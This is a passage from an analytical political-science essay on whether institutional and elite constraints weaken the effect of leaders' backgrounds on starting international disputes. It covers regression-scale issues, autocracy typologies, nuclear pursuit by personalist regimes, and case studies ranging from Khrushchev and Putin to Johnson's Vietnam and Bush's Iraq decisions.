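Horowitz and Stam used linear regression for these comparisons, although researchers usually analyse yes-or-no outcomes with a logit model. The choice matters because the two models measure interactions on different scales. A logit model with a trait T and constraint C has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bT + cC + dTC

where p is the probability of a dispute and p / (1 − p) is the odds. A d of zero means that the trait multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the level of constraint. It does not mean that the trait adds the same amount to the probability. Horowitz and Stam cite a 2004 article by Edward Norton, Hua Wang and Chunrong Ai on this problem.

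Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cautious leader has a 20 per cent chance of starting a dispute each year under weak constraint and a 4 per cent chance under strong constraint. These are odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 24. Suppose also that a bold leader doubles the odds in both cases, to 1 to 2 and 1 to 12.

| | Weak constraint | Strong constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious leader's chance of a dispute | 20% | 4% |
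| Bold leader's chance of a dispute | 33.3% | 7.7% |
| Bold leader's odds divided by cautious leader's | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bold leader's chance divided by cautious leader's | 1.67 | 1.92 |
| Difference in chance | 13.3 points | 3.7 points |

Three correct descriptions of the same leaders give different answers about whether constraint changes the effect of boldness. On the logit scale there is no moderation, because d is zero. In percentage terms, boldness matters slightly more under strong constraint, where it raises the chance of a dispute by 92 per cent, compared with 67 per cent under weak constraint. Measured as a difference in probabilities, the effect is almost three-quarters smaller under strong constraint.

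The difference in probability is the right measure of how much danger a bold leader adds. Over a century of such leaders, the weakly constrained country would have about 13 extra disputes, compared with about four for the strongly constrained one.

But this difference is poor evidence that institutions restrain leaders. A country with no rivals and friendly neighbours rarely has disputes under any leader, so even a bold leader who doubles the probability of a dispute will add few. If democracies tend to have friendlier neighbours, boldness will add fewer disputes in democracies even if their legislatures do nothing to restrain leaders. Evidence of restraint is more convincing if the effect of the trait shrinks on both scales.

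Horowitz and Stam's result for service without combat seems to meet this standard. Among leaders with none of the three backgrounds, the chance of starting a dispute was about the same in extreme autocracies as elsewhere (1.8 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 1.8), so a higher starting point in extreme autocracies cannot explain the contrast. If that chance is about 12 per cent outside extreme autocracies, service without combat multiplies the odds of starting a dispute by about 1.1 outside them and by about 3 within them. Horowitz and Stam also report consistent results from logit models.

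Their result also means that constraint had no detectable effect on leaders with none of the three backgrounds. In this sample, extreme autocracies were more likely to start conflicts only under certain leaders.

### Why soldiers might differ between regimes

Even an effect that shrinks on both scales could come from selection and training, which Horowitz and Stam emphasise, rather than from restraint. They argue that armies under firm civilian control teach officers to be cautious about war, and that politics in such countries keeps the most aggressive officers out of the top office. After the Second World War, for example, Dwight Eisenhower became president of the United States, while the more aggressive generals Curtis LeMay and Douglas MacArthur did not. Where officers take power by force, the veterans who reach the top are more likely to be the aggressive ones.

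If this is right, a combat veteran who leads a democracy and one who leads a dictatorship are coded the same way in the data but have different attitudes. Their records would then differ even if nobody restrained either of them.

Horowitz and Stam checked whether selection explains the average effect of military service by looking at leaders who took over through regular procedures after a predecessor died of natural causes. Such successors, often vice-presidents, are less likely to have been chosen because voters or elites expected war. In this group, military service without combat still nearly tripled the odds of a dispute. But the sample had only 102 leaders, and Horowitz and Stam did not divide it by regime. The result therefore supports a general effect of military background but does not explain why the effect is larger in extreme autocracies.

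The result also depends on how regimes are grouped. In a second comparison, Horowitz and Stam compared military regimes with all others from 1945 to 1999. Combat experience raised the chance of a dispute by about 7 percentage points in military regimes and lowered it by about 5 points elsewhere. Military service without combat lowered the chance by about 4 points in military regimes and raised it by about 8 elsewhere, but that difference was not statistically significant. Only 15 leaders of military regimes had served without seeing combat.

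Military regimes are not a good test of weak constraint, because the leader's fellow officers may be able to remove him. The extreme autocracy category has a similar weakness, since it combines rulers who answer to a party with rulers who answer to nobody, a distinction central to Jessica Weeks's work on autocracies. Horowitz and Stam note that using Polity's executive-constraint item instead of the autocracy category did not affect their results. But they say this about regime type as a control variable, so it may not apply to the comparisons between regimes.

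### Rebels, revolutionaries and personalist rule

Rebellion may have had similar effects in both groups partly because "rebel" covers very different people. Both Fidel Castro, who overthrew a government, and Charles de Gaulle, who led the French resistance to German occupation, count as former rebels. Horowitz and Stam attribute a rise in the number of former rebels in office in the 1940s and 1950s partly to European resistance fighters and partly to leaders of newly independent colonies. Fighting an occupier and overthrowing one's own government both take nerve, but they do not necessarily reflect the same ambitions abroad.

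Jeff Colgan and Weeks studied revolutionary leaders in a 2015 article. According to Knowt's *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, a set of study notes on the article, they argue that revolutions tend to bring to power leaders who tolerate risk and want to change their country's position in the world. Whether these leaders can use force abroad depends on the regime that emerges. International conflict followed revolutions in China, Libya, Uganda and Iraq, but not those in Peru, Myanmar or Eastern Europe after the Soviet collapse.

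This is almost exactly the moderation hypothesis, with revolutionary preferences as the trait and personalist rule as the absence of constraint. Colgan and Weeks also report that personalist dictatorships start substantially more conflicts. That finding alone does not show moderation, which would require the gap between how often revolutionary and other leaders start conflicts to be wider in personalist regimes than elsewhere.

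Even a wider gap would be hard to interpret, because revolutionaries often create the regimes they rule. The leaders most willing to attack a neighbour may also be most willing to purge their comrades, and so make their regimes personalist.

Horowitz and Stam's results suggest that revolution does not fully explain rebels' behavior. Former rebels still started more disputes after controlling for whether the leader was a revolutionary, whether the leader had taken power irregularly and whether the country had recently had a civil war. These controls make it less likely that rebels appear aggressive only because they come to power in turbulent times.

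### The conflicting evidence on age

Age is the clearest example of a trait whose effect does not simply weaken as constraints grow. In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005) studied more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002. They found that older leaders were generally more likely to start disputes and to escalate them. In personalist regimes, however, the relative risk of conflict fell as leaders aged. The risk rose with age in democracies, and rose most in regimes between democracy and autocracy.

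The effect of age rises and then falls as regimes become more democratic, so a single interaction coefficient cannot describe it. It is also unclear what age measures, because an old dictator has often been in power for decades and his age may reflect security in office, while an old prime minister may have been in office for only a year. The number of pairings also overstates the effective sample size, because the same leader appears in many pairs and years.

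Research on close elections casts doubt on the 2005 study's result for democracies. In *Leader age and international conflict*, Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager compared countries where an older candidate narrowly beat a much younger one with countries where the younger candidate narrowly won. Countries that elected the older candidate were much less likely to engage in military conflict, the opposite of what the 2005 study found.

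The close-election result is more credible for elected leaders, because a simple comparison of old and young leaders cannot rule out that countries choose older leaders when danger is rising. The outcomes also differ slightly, since one is taking part in a conflict and the other is starting one. The older candidates may also have differed from their rivals in experience or ideology, so the close-election result does not show that ageing itself makes people cautious.

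Whatever the reason, these elections show that replacing one democratic leader with another can greatly affect whether the country fights. Democratic institutions therefore do not eliminate leaders' influence. But Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager studied only democracies, so their result cannot show whether the same age difference would matter more in a dictatorship.

### A single score for willingness to use force

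Studies of one experience at a time miss leaders whose boldness has other sources. Carter and Smith tried to solve this by estimating every leader's underlying willingness to use force, using the same kind of statistical model that V-Dem uses for its experts. In their simplest version, the probability that leader i has background characteristic j is

logit⁻¹[β(j) × (θ(i) − α(j))]

where logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The leader's hawkishness is θ(i), α(j) reflects how rare the characteristic is, and β(j) measures how well it separates hawks from doves. The model estimates all three together from 11 characteristics of 2,965 leaders. These include military service, combat, rebellion and taking power irregularly, for example in a coup.

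Carter and Smith also produced three richer versions. One adds political orientation and psychology, another uses 36 characteristics from LEAD, and the last combines both. According to the documentation for peacesciencer, a software package for conflict research, Carter and Smith's analyses favour the version with 11 characteristics plus politics and psychology. But the political and psychological data are limited. The psychological scores, from Jonathan Keller's research on leaders in crises, cover 42 leaders, and the broadest measure of ideology covers 1,199.

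The scores are useful partly because, as Carter and Smith point out, some earlier indicators of hawkishness depend on leaders' own conflicts. An index that gives more weight to whatever predicted disputes in the past will seem to predict those same disputes. Carter and Smith avoid this problem in their 11-characteristic versions but not entirely in the longer ones. They had no clear theory about whether being a lawyer, an orphan or a father of many children should make a leader more hawkish, so they checked how each characteristic correlated with starting disputes and reversed the coding of 14 of them to match the correlations.

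They also report that military service separates hawks from doves better than rebellion does. This finding may be due to a labelling error. In their results for the 11-characteristic version, rebellion appears as the rarest experience, although about a quarter of leaders had been rebels. In the 36-characteristic version, where the labels match the data, service and rebellion are almost equally informative.

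### When background is a better guide in one regime than another

Carter and Smith's scores also pose a problem for comparing regimes. In the simplest version, leaders with none of the 11 experiences get almost the same score whether they are reckless or timid. That score is near the bottom of the scale, which runs from −0.67 to 1.99. The problem probably affects democracies most, since elected leaders almost never took power in a coup and are less likely to have been career soldiers.

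If a background score tracks leaders' attitudes to risk less closely in democracies than in autocracies, it can produce false evidence that democracy damps leaders' influence. Suppose a leader's attitude to risk affects national risk equally everywhere, with a pass-through of 0.8. Researchers can't observe the attitude, so they use a background score that correlates with it. If the attitude and the score are both measured in standard deviations, a difference of one in the score predicts a difference in national risk equal to the pass-through times the correlation. With invented correlations of 0.5 in autocracies and 0.25 in democracies, the predicted differences are 0.4 and 0.2. The researchers would conclude that democracy halves the leader's influence, although in this example it doesn't reduce that influence at all.

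The error can also go in the opposite direction. Some autocracies have conscripted on a large scale, and where the state conscripts nearly everyone, military service is weak evidence of a person's character.

Leaders' backgrounds may also reflect something other than appetite for risk. Horowitz and Stam cite a survey of retired American officers in which those who had seen combat were less sensitive to risk but more restrictive about when the country should use force. A veteran could therefore be bolder than average and still start fewer wars. If combat experience has no average effect on disputes, that may be because these two effects cancel out, not because institutions hold veterans back.

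A leader's hawkishness is also hard to separate from the type of regime. The online textbook chapter *Unchecked Interests* combines Carter and Smith's scores with measures of democracy to study how leaders' interests and the limits on them affect war. But a coup raises a leader's hawkishness score and often weakens the limits on the leader's power. Few former coup leaders govern strong democracies, so a model that compares them with those who rule dictatorships has to rely on assumptions in place of the missing cases.

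### What the tests support together

| Research | Trait | Comparison | Does constraint weaken the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Stam | Service without combat | Extreme autocracies and other regimes | Yes, strongly |
| Horowitz and Stam | Combat | Extreme autocracies and other regimes | Yes, but less certain |
| Horowitz and Stam | Rebellion | Extreme autocracies and other regimes | No clear difference |
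| Horowitz, McDermott and Stam | Age | Personalist regimes, democracies and those in between | No; the direction changes |
| Colgan and Weeks | Revolutionary origins | Personalist and other regimes | Predicted; a higher average for personalist regimes is not enough to confirm it |
| Carter's study of crises | Hawkishness | Leaders secure and insecure in office | Yes, where removal is likely |
| *Leader age and international conflict* | Age | Democracies only | No comparison, but a large effect under strong constraint |

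These results suggest that some backgrounds linked to the use of force predict disputes better where constraints are weak. They do not support a general rule that strong institutions make leaders' backgrounds irrelevant to conflict. The evidence is best for military service. Carter found that hawks and doves behave more alike when they are likely to lose office. His finding adds some support because he measured the threat of removal instead of relying on a broad regime label. But countries that elect hawks are often already facing danger, which complicates his comparison too.

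The largest gap in the evidence concerns war. Horowitz and Stam found that leaders with military service but no combat experience were more likely to start wars as well as disputes, but they did not compare regime types for wars because there were too few wars. If institutions reduce gambles far more than ordinary risks, as in the worked example of pass-through, a sample of mostly minor disputes would show little of their main benefit.

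## How elites restrain dictators, and when they cannot

Horowitz and Stam's category of extreme autocracies includes both regimes where colleagues could dismiss the ruler and regimes where the ruler could have those colleagues shot. Weeks argues in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that this difference matters as much for war as the difference between democracy and dictatorship.

### What insiders need in order to punish a leader

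A dictator's insiders are the politburo members, generals and ministers who share power with him. To punish him for a reckless decision, they have to know about it, agree that it was bad, act together and survive the attempt. The prospect of punishment may be enough to restrain him.

Acting together is hard because each insider has to guess what the others will do. Suppose a minister wants the leader gone. Let p be his estimate of the chance that a plot succeeds, G what he gains by joining a successful plot instead of staying out, and L what he loses by joining one that fails. He joins if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

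p > L / (G + L)

If a member of the elite would gain as much from a successful move against the dictator as he would lose from a failed one, he joins once he thinks success is more likely than not. If failure means prison or death, so that the loss is nine times the gain, he has to be more than 90 per cent sure of success. He can hardly become that sure without talking to his colleagues, and any of them might report him.

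A leader who controls the secret police therefore raises L, and his informers keep p low by making such conversations dangerous. Controlling appointments reduces G. A minister with his own following in the party can expect to keep his post under a new leader, but a cousin of the dictator, or an unknown whom the dictator promoted, will probably lose his post when the dictator does. For such people G may be negative, and then even certain success would not make a challenge worthwhile. A leader with both powers can also promote people who share his views, and he can plan in secret with a few aides so that other insiders learn of the decision too late.

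### Machines, juntas, bosses and strongmen

Weeks divides autocracies by whether insiders can punish the leader and by whether civilians or officers run the regime.

| | Insiders can punish the leader | The leader dominates the insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Machine (Soviet Union after Stalin) | Boss (Stalin, Saddam Hussein) |
| Military | Junta (Argentina, 1976–83) | Strongman (Idi Amin in Uganda) |

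She coded the types from answers that Barbara Geddes had collected for an earlier classification of dictatorships. Some of the questions are about the role of the armed forces. Others are about the leader's personal power, and the answers to these, like the personalism index, partly record what a ruler has chosen to do.

Weeks then compared how often each type started militarized disputes between 1946 and 1999. Machines were no more likely than democracies to start them, but juntas, bosses and strongmen were. Insiders can punish a junta's leader, but these insiders are military officers. *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (Kim 2016) summarises Weeks's argument that military training makes people readier to see the status quo as threatening and force as effective. A junta's members may therefore not regard an attack as a mistake.

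Weeks also finds that personalist rulers win fewer of the wars they start, yet can survive all but the most serious defeats. Argentina's generals forced out Leopoldo Galtieri within days of the surrender in the Falklands in 1982, whereas Saddam Hussein ruled for another 12 years after a coalition drove his army from Kuwait. The survival of personalist rulers is stronger evidence that they escape punishment than their defeats are that they are reckless. They may also lose because rulers who fear coups often weaken their own armies. Saddam, for example, limited communication even between senior officers.

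Her theory attributes the belligerence of personalist regimes to both weak restraint and selection, since people who fight their way to personal rule tend to be unusually violent and ambitious. A leader's survival in office after defeat is evidence of weak restraint, but a higher average rate of disputes fits both explanations.

Selection also complicates the claim that traits matter more where constraints are weak. According to Kim, Weeks considers a leader's background largely redundant in personalist regimes, because these regimes tend to select violent leaders anyway. If personalist rulers are that similar, their traits will vary too little to look important, even where nobody restrains them. Weeks's own results concern average rates of disputes, so they do not show that constraints change the effect of traits.

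### Do dangerous neighbours explain the pattern?

Kim offers another reason why military regimes start disputes. A country whose neighbours claim its territory needs a large army, and a large army can seize power. The threat also makes disputes more likely, whoever governs. Kim finds that juntas were two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with territorial rivals as in those with no rivals.

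Kim then re-estimated the link between regimes and disputes for 1946–2000, using nearly 850,000 yearly observations of pairs of states. Some models control for territorial rivalry. Others use random effects, which give each pair its own underlying rate of disputes, since some pairs have more disputes than others for reasons that no dataset records. The following comparison converts the coefficients into odds relative to democracies, whose odds are set at 1.

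| Regime | Basic model | With territorial rivalry | With differences between pairs | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Boss | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

Bosses, the civilian personalist rulers, start the most disputes in every model, which supports Weeks's argument about them. Juntas start significantly more disputes than machines only in the basic model. The estimates weaken her claim that machines are as peaceful as democracies, because machines have significantly higher odds of starting a dispute than democracies once the model allows for differences between pairs of countries.

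The table also compares regimes that differ mainly in whether insiders can restrain the leader. With both adjustments, the odds of a dispute are about 2.1 times as high for a boss as for a machine. They are only about 1.3 times as high for a strongman as for a junta, and that gap may well be due to chance. The evidence that insiders prevent disputes therefore comes mostly from civilian regimes.

Controlling for rivalry can remove part of the effect being measured. One of Kim's two measures counts two states as rivals after three militarized disputes over the same issues, so a ruler who keeps attacking a neighbour helps create the rivalry that then seems to explain his attacks. Kim acknowledges treating rivalries as given. But the gap between juntas and machines also disappears when the model omits rivalry and accounts for differences between pairs of states.

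Some of the disagreement comes from coding. Kim objects that Weeks leaves about 30 per cent of autocratic country-years in a residual category, and uses a later classification by Geddes, Wright and Frantz instead. Kim and Weeks therefore sometimes classify the same government differently. Both also initially treat the state that made the first military move as the initiator, although that state may have been pre-empting an attack. Kim got similar results when counting only states that wanted to change the status quo, and when replacing disputes with uses of force or international crises.

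### Personalist rulers and nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapons programme is a longer-term risk than a border clash. It can cost a poor country a large part of its income and bring sanctions or an attack before the weapon is ready. Earlier studies mostly compared democracies with all autocracies and found that regime type made little difference. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, separated personalist regimes from the rest for 1946 to 2009.

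Some scholars argue that personalist rulers have stronger motives to seek nuclear weapons and face fewer obstacles. A ruler who fears foreign intervention could build a good conventional army, but its generals might overthrow him. Scientists working on a bomb are less of a threat. He can also spend heavily on the programme because he has no colleagues who could insist on using the money elsewhere.

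Historians disagree about when some nuclear weapons programmes began, so Way and Weeks used two sets of dates. Personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 per cent of their years by one set and 7 per cent by the other, compared with 2.7 and 2.1 per cent for all other regimes. Personalist regimes could have higher figures merely because their programmes take longer, since every year of pursuit counts. Libya, for example, pursued a bomb from 1970 to 2003 without getting one.

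Way and Weeks therefore also estimated the chance that a country without a programme would start one. They used a Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β′x)

Here h₀(t) is the underlying risk of a start at time t, x contains the regime type and control variables, and β measures their effects. In the simplest version of the model, personalist regimes had 2.49 times the risk of other regimes. The p-values ranged from 0.023 to 0.089 across versions, so the evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming.

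The result is based on few cases, with 17 programme starts in one set of dates and 15 in the other. If personalist regimes accounted for 15 per cent of the years at risk (an assumed figure), they would be expected to account for two or three of the 17 starts if their risk were no higher than other regimes', and about five if it were 2.49 times as high. The result would then depend on two or three decisions, and reclassifying one of those regimes could change it noticeably.

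To account for security threats, Way and Weeks control for the number of land borders in their main models. They leave out rivalries and past disputes because personalist rulers may cause those themselves, whereas Kim includes rivalries because they may help determine which regime a country gets. Both concerns are reasonable, but the choice mattered little in this case, since personalist regimes still pursued nuclear weapons more often when Way and Weeks added several measures of rivalry. The result also held when they removed North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time. The published article, *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks 2014), reports the same main finding.

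The study can't separate the effect of the ruler's wishes from the effect of his colleagues' weakness. Former rebels appear more likely than other leaders to seek nuclear weapons, and rebels who win power are also well placed to build personalist regimes, in which colleagues have little power to restrain the ruler.

### Khrushchev's colleagues, 1957 and 1964

Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues twice tried to remove him. In June 1957 a majority of the Presidium, as the Soviet politburo was then called, voted against him. He insisted that only the larger Central Committee could dismiss a party leader. The defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, supplied aircraft to bring the committee's members to Moscow, and the KGB, the secret police, also supported Khrushchev. The Central Committee kept him and expelled his main opponents from the leadership.

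The plotters who removed Khrushchev in 1964 prepared better. Leonid Brezhnev and Nikolai Podgorny sounded out Central Committee members over several months, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Semichastny, joined them. Khrushchev heard a warning through his son but had no police force of his own to investigate it. On 12 October Brezhnev telephoned him at his Black Sea holiday house and summoned him to Moscow. The Presidium criticised him for two days, and the Central Committee then accepted his retirement. Nearly all the other top officials kept their posts, so they had risked less by joining the plot than Stalin's ministers would have.

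When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, a draft of the charges accused him of risking war over Suez, Berlin and Cuba. But the Presidium had approved his 1962 plan to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Its members knew about the plan and could have acted together, but they did not agree at the time that it was bad. Their complaints about farming, party reorganisations and his rudeness may have mattered more to his removal than Cuba did. The episode is good evidence that Soviet insiders could punish a leader, but much weaker evidence that they could stop a gamble in time.

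In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), the historian Joseph Torigian argues that personal prestige and control of the security services decided Soviet and Chinese power struggles more than votes did. Khrushchev's survival in 1957 fits this argument well, since he lost the Presidium vote but stayed in power. Even in a machine, insiders' ability to restrain a leader may depend on which side the police chief takes.

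### Putin's decision to invade Ukraine

On 21 February 2022, three days before the full-scale invasion, Vladimir Putin asked the members of his Security Council on television whether Russia should recognise two separatist regions in eastern Ukraine. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, Putin told him to speak plainly. Putin didn't ask the council to debate an invasion. The next day the upper house of parliament authorised the use of force abroad with no votes against.

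A much smaller group did the real planning. Accounts usually include the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, and often a few security officials who distrusted the West. Max Seddon and colleagues reported in the Financial Times in 2023 that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, learned of the invasion only hours before it began. Their sources were anonymous, and after Russia failed to take Kyiv, many officials had a reason to claim nobody had told them. But Russian units also received their orders very late, which suggests the secrecy was real.

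Most insiders therefore could not object before the decision, and they had little chance of acting together afterwards. Putin had appointed the heads of the security agencies and, in 2016, created a National Guard under his former bodyguard, Viktor Zolotov. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his men towards Moscow in June 2023, no minister or serving general publicly joined him, and he died in a plane crash two months later.

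Better-informed insiders might not have opposed the war. Some of Putin's closest advisers were as hostile to Ukraine as he was, and many officials expected a quick victory. Even a politburo with the power to refuse might have approved the invasion, as the Soviet Presidium approved sending missiles to Cuba. But it would probably have heard more about the plan's weaknesses, and it could have dismissed Putin when the plan failed.

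### How constrained is Xi Jinping?

Way and Weeks's index classifies Mao Zedong as a personalist ruler, but not Jiang Zemin, who led China in the 1990s. Scholars disagree about how far Xi Jinping has returned the country to personalist rule like Mao's. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader with a Politburo Standing Committee made up of his allies.

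Susan Shirk, a political scientist and former American diplomat, argued in 2018 that China was returning to personalistic rule. She worried that officials would compete to show loyalty and stop reporting bad news. Alice Miller, of the Hoover Institution, had argued in 2014 that Xi was carrying out a programme the leadership had agreed on before he took office. Cheng Li, then at the Brookings Institution, also argued in a 2016 book that collective leadership and competition between factions had survived. Miller's and Li's arguments were reasonable at the time, but they predate the end of presidential term limits and the leadership chosen in 2022.

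The military purges make those arguments harder to defend. In October 2022 the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, consisted of Xi and six officers. The party expelled Li Shangfu in 2024, and He Weidong and Miao Hua in 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Liu Zhenli, the head of the joint staff, and Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, whose father had served with Xi's father. Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the official in charge of military discipline, remained.

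The purges may be a sign of weakness, as some analysts think, because Xi had promoted several of these men himself and evidently could not rely on them. But his distrust of his generals doesn't mean that anyone else can restrain him. An officer who now considers joining a plot has seen that neither high rank nor family ties protect him, and he cannot know which colleagues are under investigation, so in the earlier formula L is high and p is low.

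Xi still faces other limits. He depends on a large bureaucracy to inform him and carry out his orders. In 2025 the Politburo reviewed rules for the party commissions that coordinate policy, which some observers read as a sign that he was delegating more. In December 2022 the government abandoned its strict Covid controls after protests and mounting economic costs. These limits make some policies harder or slower to carry out, but none of them gives insiders a way to remove him. The Central Committee has the formal power to replace a party leader, as the Soviet Central Committee did, but no public evidence shows that it could use this power against Xi. China in 2026 therefore looks closer to Weeks's boss regimes than to her machines.

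Xi has not started a war, but that could reflect either his own caution or strong constraints on him. The purges may delay an invasion of Taiwan because they removed experienced commanders whom Xi would need. They may also raise the risk of one, because they gave the remaining officers a strong reason not to tell him that it would fail.

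## Elites as the main constraint on democratic leaders deciding for war

Insiders also restrain elected leaders, who cannot have them killed and must bargain with them instead. Saunders (2024), in *The Insiders' Game*, argues that American presidents deciding on war answer first to three groups of insiders: legislators, military leaders and senior officials. Most theories of democracy and war give the main role to voters, and treat legislators and officials as people who pass on what voters want.

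Saunders first argues that voters pay little attention to foreign policy. Karlin, in Karlin and Burrows, *Elizabeth Saunders’ “The Insiders’ Game”* (2026), a pair of separate reviews, notes a survey Saunders cites in which only 8 per cent of respondents knew how many American combat troops were in Iraq in 2012. Voters also do not reliably reward success, and the killing of Osama bin Laden raised Barack Obama's approval for only a few weeks. On most questions of war, people follow politicians and officers they trust. If these elites agree, the public usually goes along, but if they quarrel for long enough, voters start to pay attention. A president who keeps them united can therefore keep the support of most of the public.

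### What insiders can withhold and what a president can offer

Saunders divides the costs that insiders can impose into two kinds. Resource costs use up a president's time and political capital, for example when senators hold up his health bill. Informational costs arise when insiders tell each other or the public that a war is going badly. An adviser who puts a warning on record also makes failure more damaging, since critics can later show that the president knew the risks.

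| Group | What they can do to the president | What he can offer them |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Block bills and appointments, hold hearings, criticise the war | A vote on the war, help with other policies |
| Military leaders | Predict failure, leak, carry out orders slowly | More troops, control over strategy |
| Senior officials | Resign, leak, refuse to defend the decision | Promotion, influence on other policies |

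The president can also decide who hears what. A simple inequality shows how the two tools work together. Suppose an insider supports a war if

pB + s > c

where p is his estimate of the chance of success, B the value he places on success, s what the president gives him for his support, and c the cost he expects from the war. With B at 10 and c at 6, he needs to think success more than 60 per cent likely. A favour worth 2 lowers that to 40 per cent. The president can get the same result by keeping pessimistic estimates away from him, so that p rises.

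This argument challenges selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed. They reason that a dictator can reward his few supporters individually after a failed war, whereas an elected leader has too many voters to reward this way and must give them victory. But if an elected leader mainly needs the support of a few dozen insiders, he can reward them individually too, and he has less reason to choose only wars he can win.

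### Why the bargaining favours war

Saunders argues, for three reasons, that hawkish presidents find it easier than dovish ones to follow their own inclinations. She does not claim that all insiders are hawks.

Dovish presidents fear looking weak, so they appoint some hawks to senior posts, where they can watch decisions from inside and object to them. Democratic presidents, for example, have often chosen Republican defence secretaries. Doves also tend to have larger domestic programmes, which a fight over national security could endanger. A hawk outside the president's circle gains little from endorsing peace, while a dove who supports a war may help his own career. At the book's launch, transcribed in Brookings' *The Insiders’ Game* (2024), Saunders asked her audience to imagine what a Democratic president would have to give John Bolton, a well-known hawk, to make him argue publicly against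 a war.

Leaders sometimes make visible concessions to win hawks' support. In 2010 Obama needed Republican votes in the Senate to ratify New START, an arms control treaty with Russia, and his administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the American nuclear weapons complex. Hawks who want a war can often satisfy doves with a procedural concession, such as a vote in Congress or a resolution at the United Nations.

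This leads to two typical failures. In the "dove's curse", a reluctant president fights with just enough force to avoid defeat and cannot get out of the war. Saunders gives the example of Harry Truman, who fought in Korea after Republicans had accused him of losing China to the Communists. In the "hawk's misadventure", a president who wants to fight meets too little resistance from elites at the start.

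### Vietnam, 1964–65

Lyndon Johnson won the 1964 election by a landslide, and few voters knew much about Vietnam. He also doubted the war, telling his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, in May 1964 that he did not think Vietnam was worth fighting for but could not see how to get out. *The War Bells Have Rung* (Herring 2015) reports that as late as July 1965 he said he did not want "to be known as a War President". *War and the Inner Circle* (Saunders 2015) therefore looks for the pressure on him among insiders.

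Congress had authorised force in August 1964, with only two senators opposed. Johnson began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in March 1965 and landed Marines the same month. On 28 July he announced that he would raise troop numbers from 75,000 to 125,000, and he privately agreed to send another 50,000 by the end of the year. Two days after the announcement he signed the law creating Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and a week later he signed the Voting Rights Act. According to Bator in *No Good Choices*, Johnson believed that Congress would have killed these and his other Great Society reforms if he had backed away in Vietnam.

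Johnson gave the generals troops and a more aggressive ground strategy, but he refused to call up the reserves, which would have started a public debate about the cost. The Wilson Quarterly's *Dereliction of Duty*, a review of H. R. McMaster's book on the period, describes Johnson as often more worried about a revolt by the Joint Chiefs of Staff than about whether gradual escalation was working. He reassured Republicans by sending Henry Cabot Lodge, their vice-presidential candidate in 1960, back to Saigon as ambassador. When his vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, wrote a memorandum against escalation in February 1965, Johnson shut him out of meetings on Vietnam for months.

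Humphrey's memorandum also suggests that politics left Johnson a choice. Humphrey argued that 1965 was the safest year to accept the political damage of withdrawing, because the Republicans had just suffered a crushing defeat. Democrats held 68 of the 100 Senate seats, and several of the most senior among them privately doubted the war. *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* (Logevall, 2004) argues that nobody forced the decision on Johnson and that he could expect a large war to harm him badly. By July he had few options left, partly because his own decisions since March had put his credibility at stake.

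The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because Johnson may have sincerely but wrongly believed that hawks would wreck his programme. In that case the constraint depended on his own judgement, and a president less afraid of humiliation might have resisted it. Humphrey, who would have replaced him, recommended the opposite course, although he might have felt the pressure differently as president.

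Andrew Payne, another political scientist, gives voters a larger role. According to a review of his book on the blog *O que é este blog?*, he finds that electoral self-interest shaped presidents' decisions about troops in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. The timing of Johnson's response to attacks in Vietnam supports this. He did not retaliate when guerrillas killed American servicemen at Bien Hoa air base two days before the 1964 election, but he bombed North Vietnam after a similar attack the following February. The election helps explain why he waited, but it is less helpful in explaining why he escalated so far in 1965, when the next presidential election was more than three years away.

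### Iraq, 2002–03

George W. Bush wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, and his vice-president and defence secretary strongly agreed. He still needed the support of some doves, but winning it took few concessions. In September 2002 he took the dispute to the United Nations, as his cautious secretary of state, Colin Powell, had urged. In October Congress authorised the use of force, with 29 of the 50 Democratic senators in favour. House Democrats were harder to persuade, voting 126 to 81 against it.

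Powell's support mattered more than most votes because the public trusted him. Karlin cites Saunders's finding that Powell said yes when Bush asked him in January 2003 whether he would back an invasion. Powell's earlier warnings had not changed Bush's mind. In February, Powell presented the case against Iraq to the Security Council, which made it harder for other doubters to claim that informed people shared their doubts.

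The Bush administration's treatment of two officials gave others a reason to keep high estimates of what the Iraq war would require to themselves. Lawrence Lindsey, Bush's economic adviser, suggested that the war might cost up to $200 billion, several times the administration's later projection, and Bush removed him in December 2002. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told senators that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers, and the deputy defence secretary publicly dismissed the figure. Burrows writes that the administration fired Shinseki, but he served out his term and retired that June.

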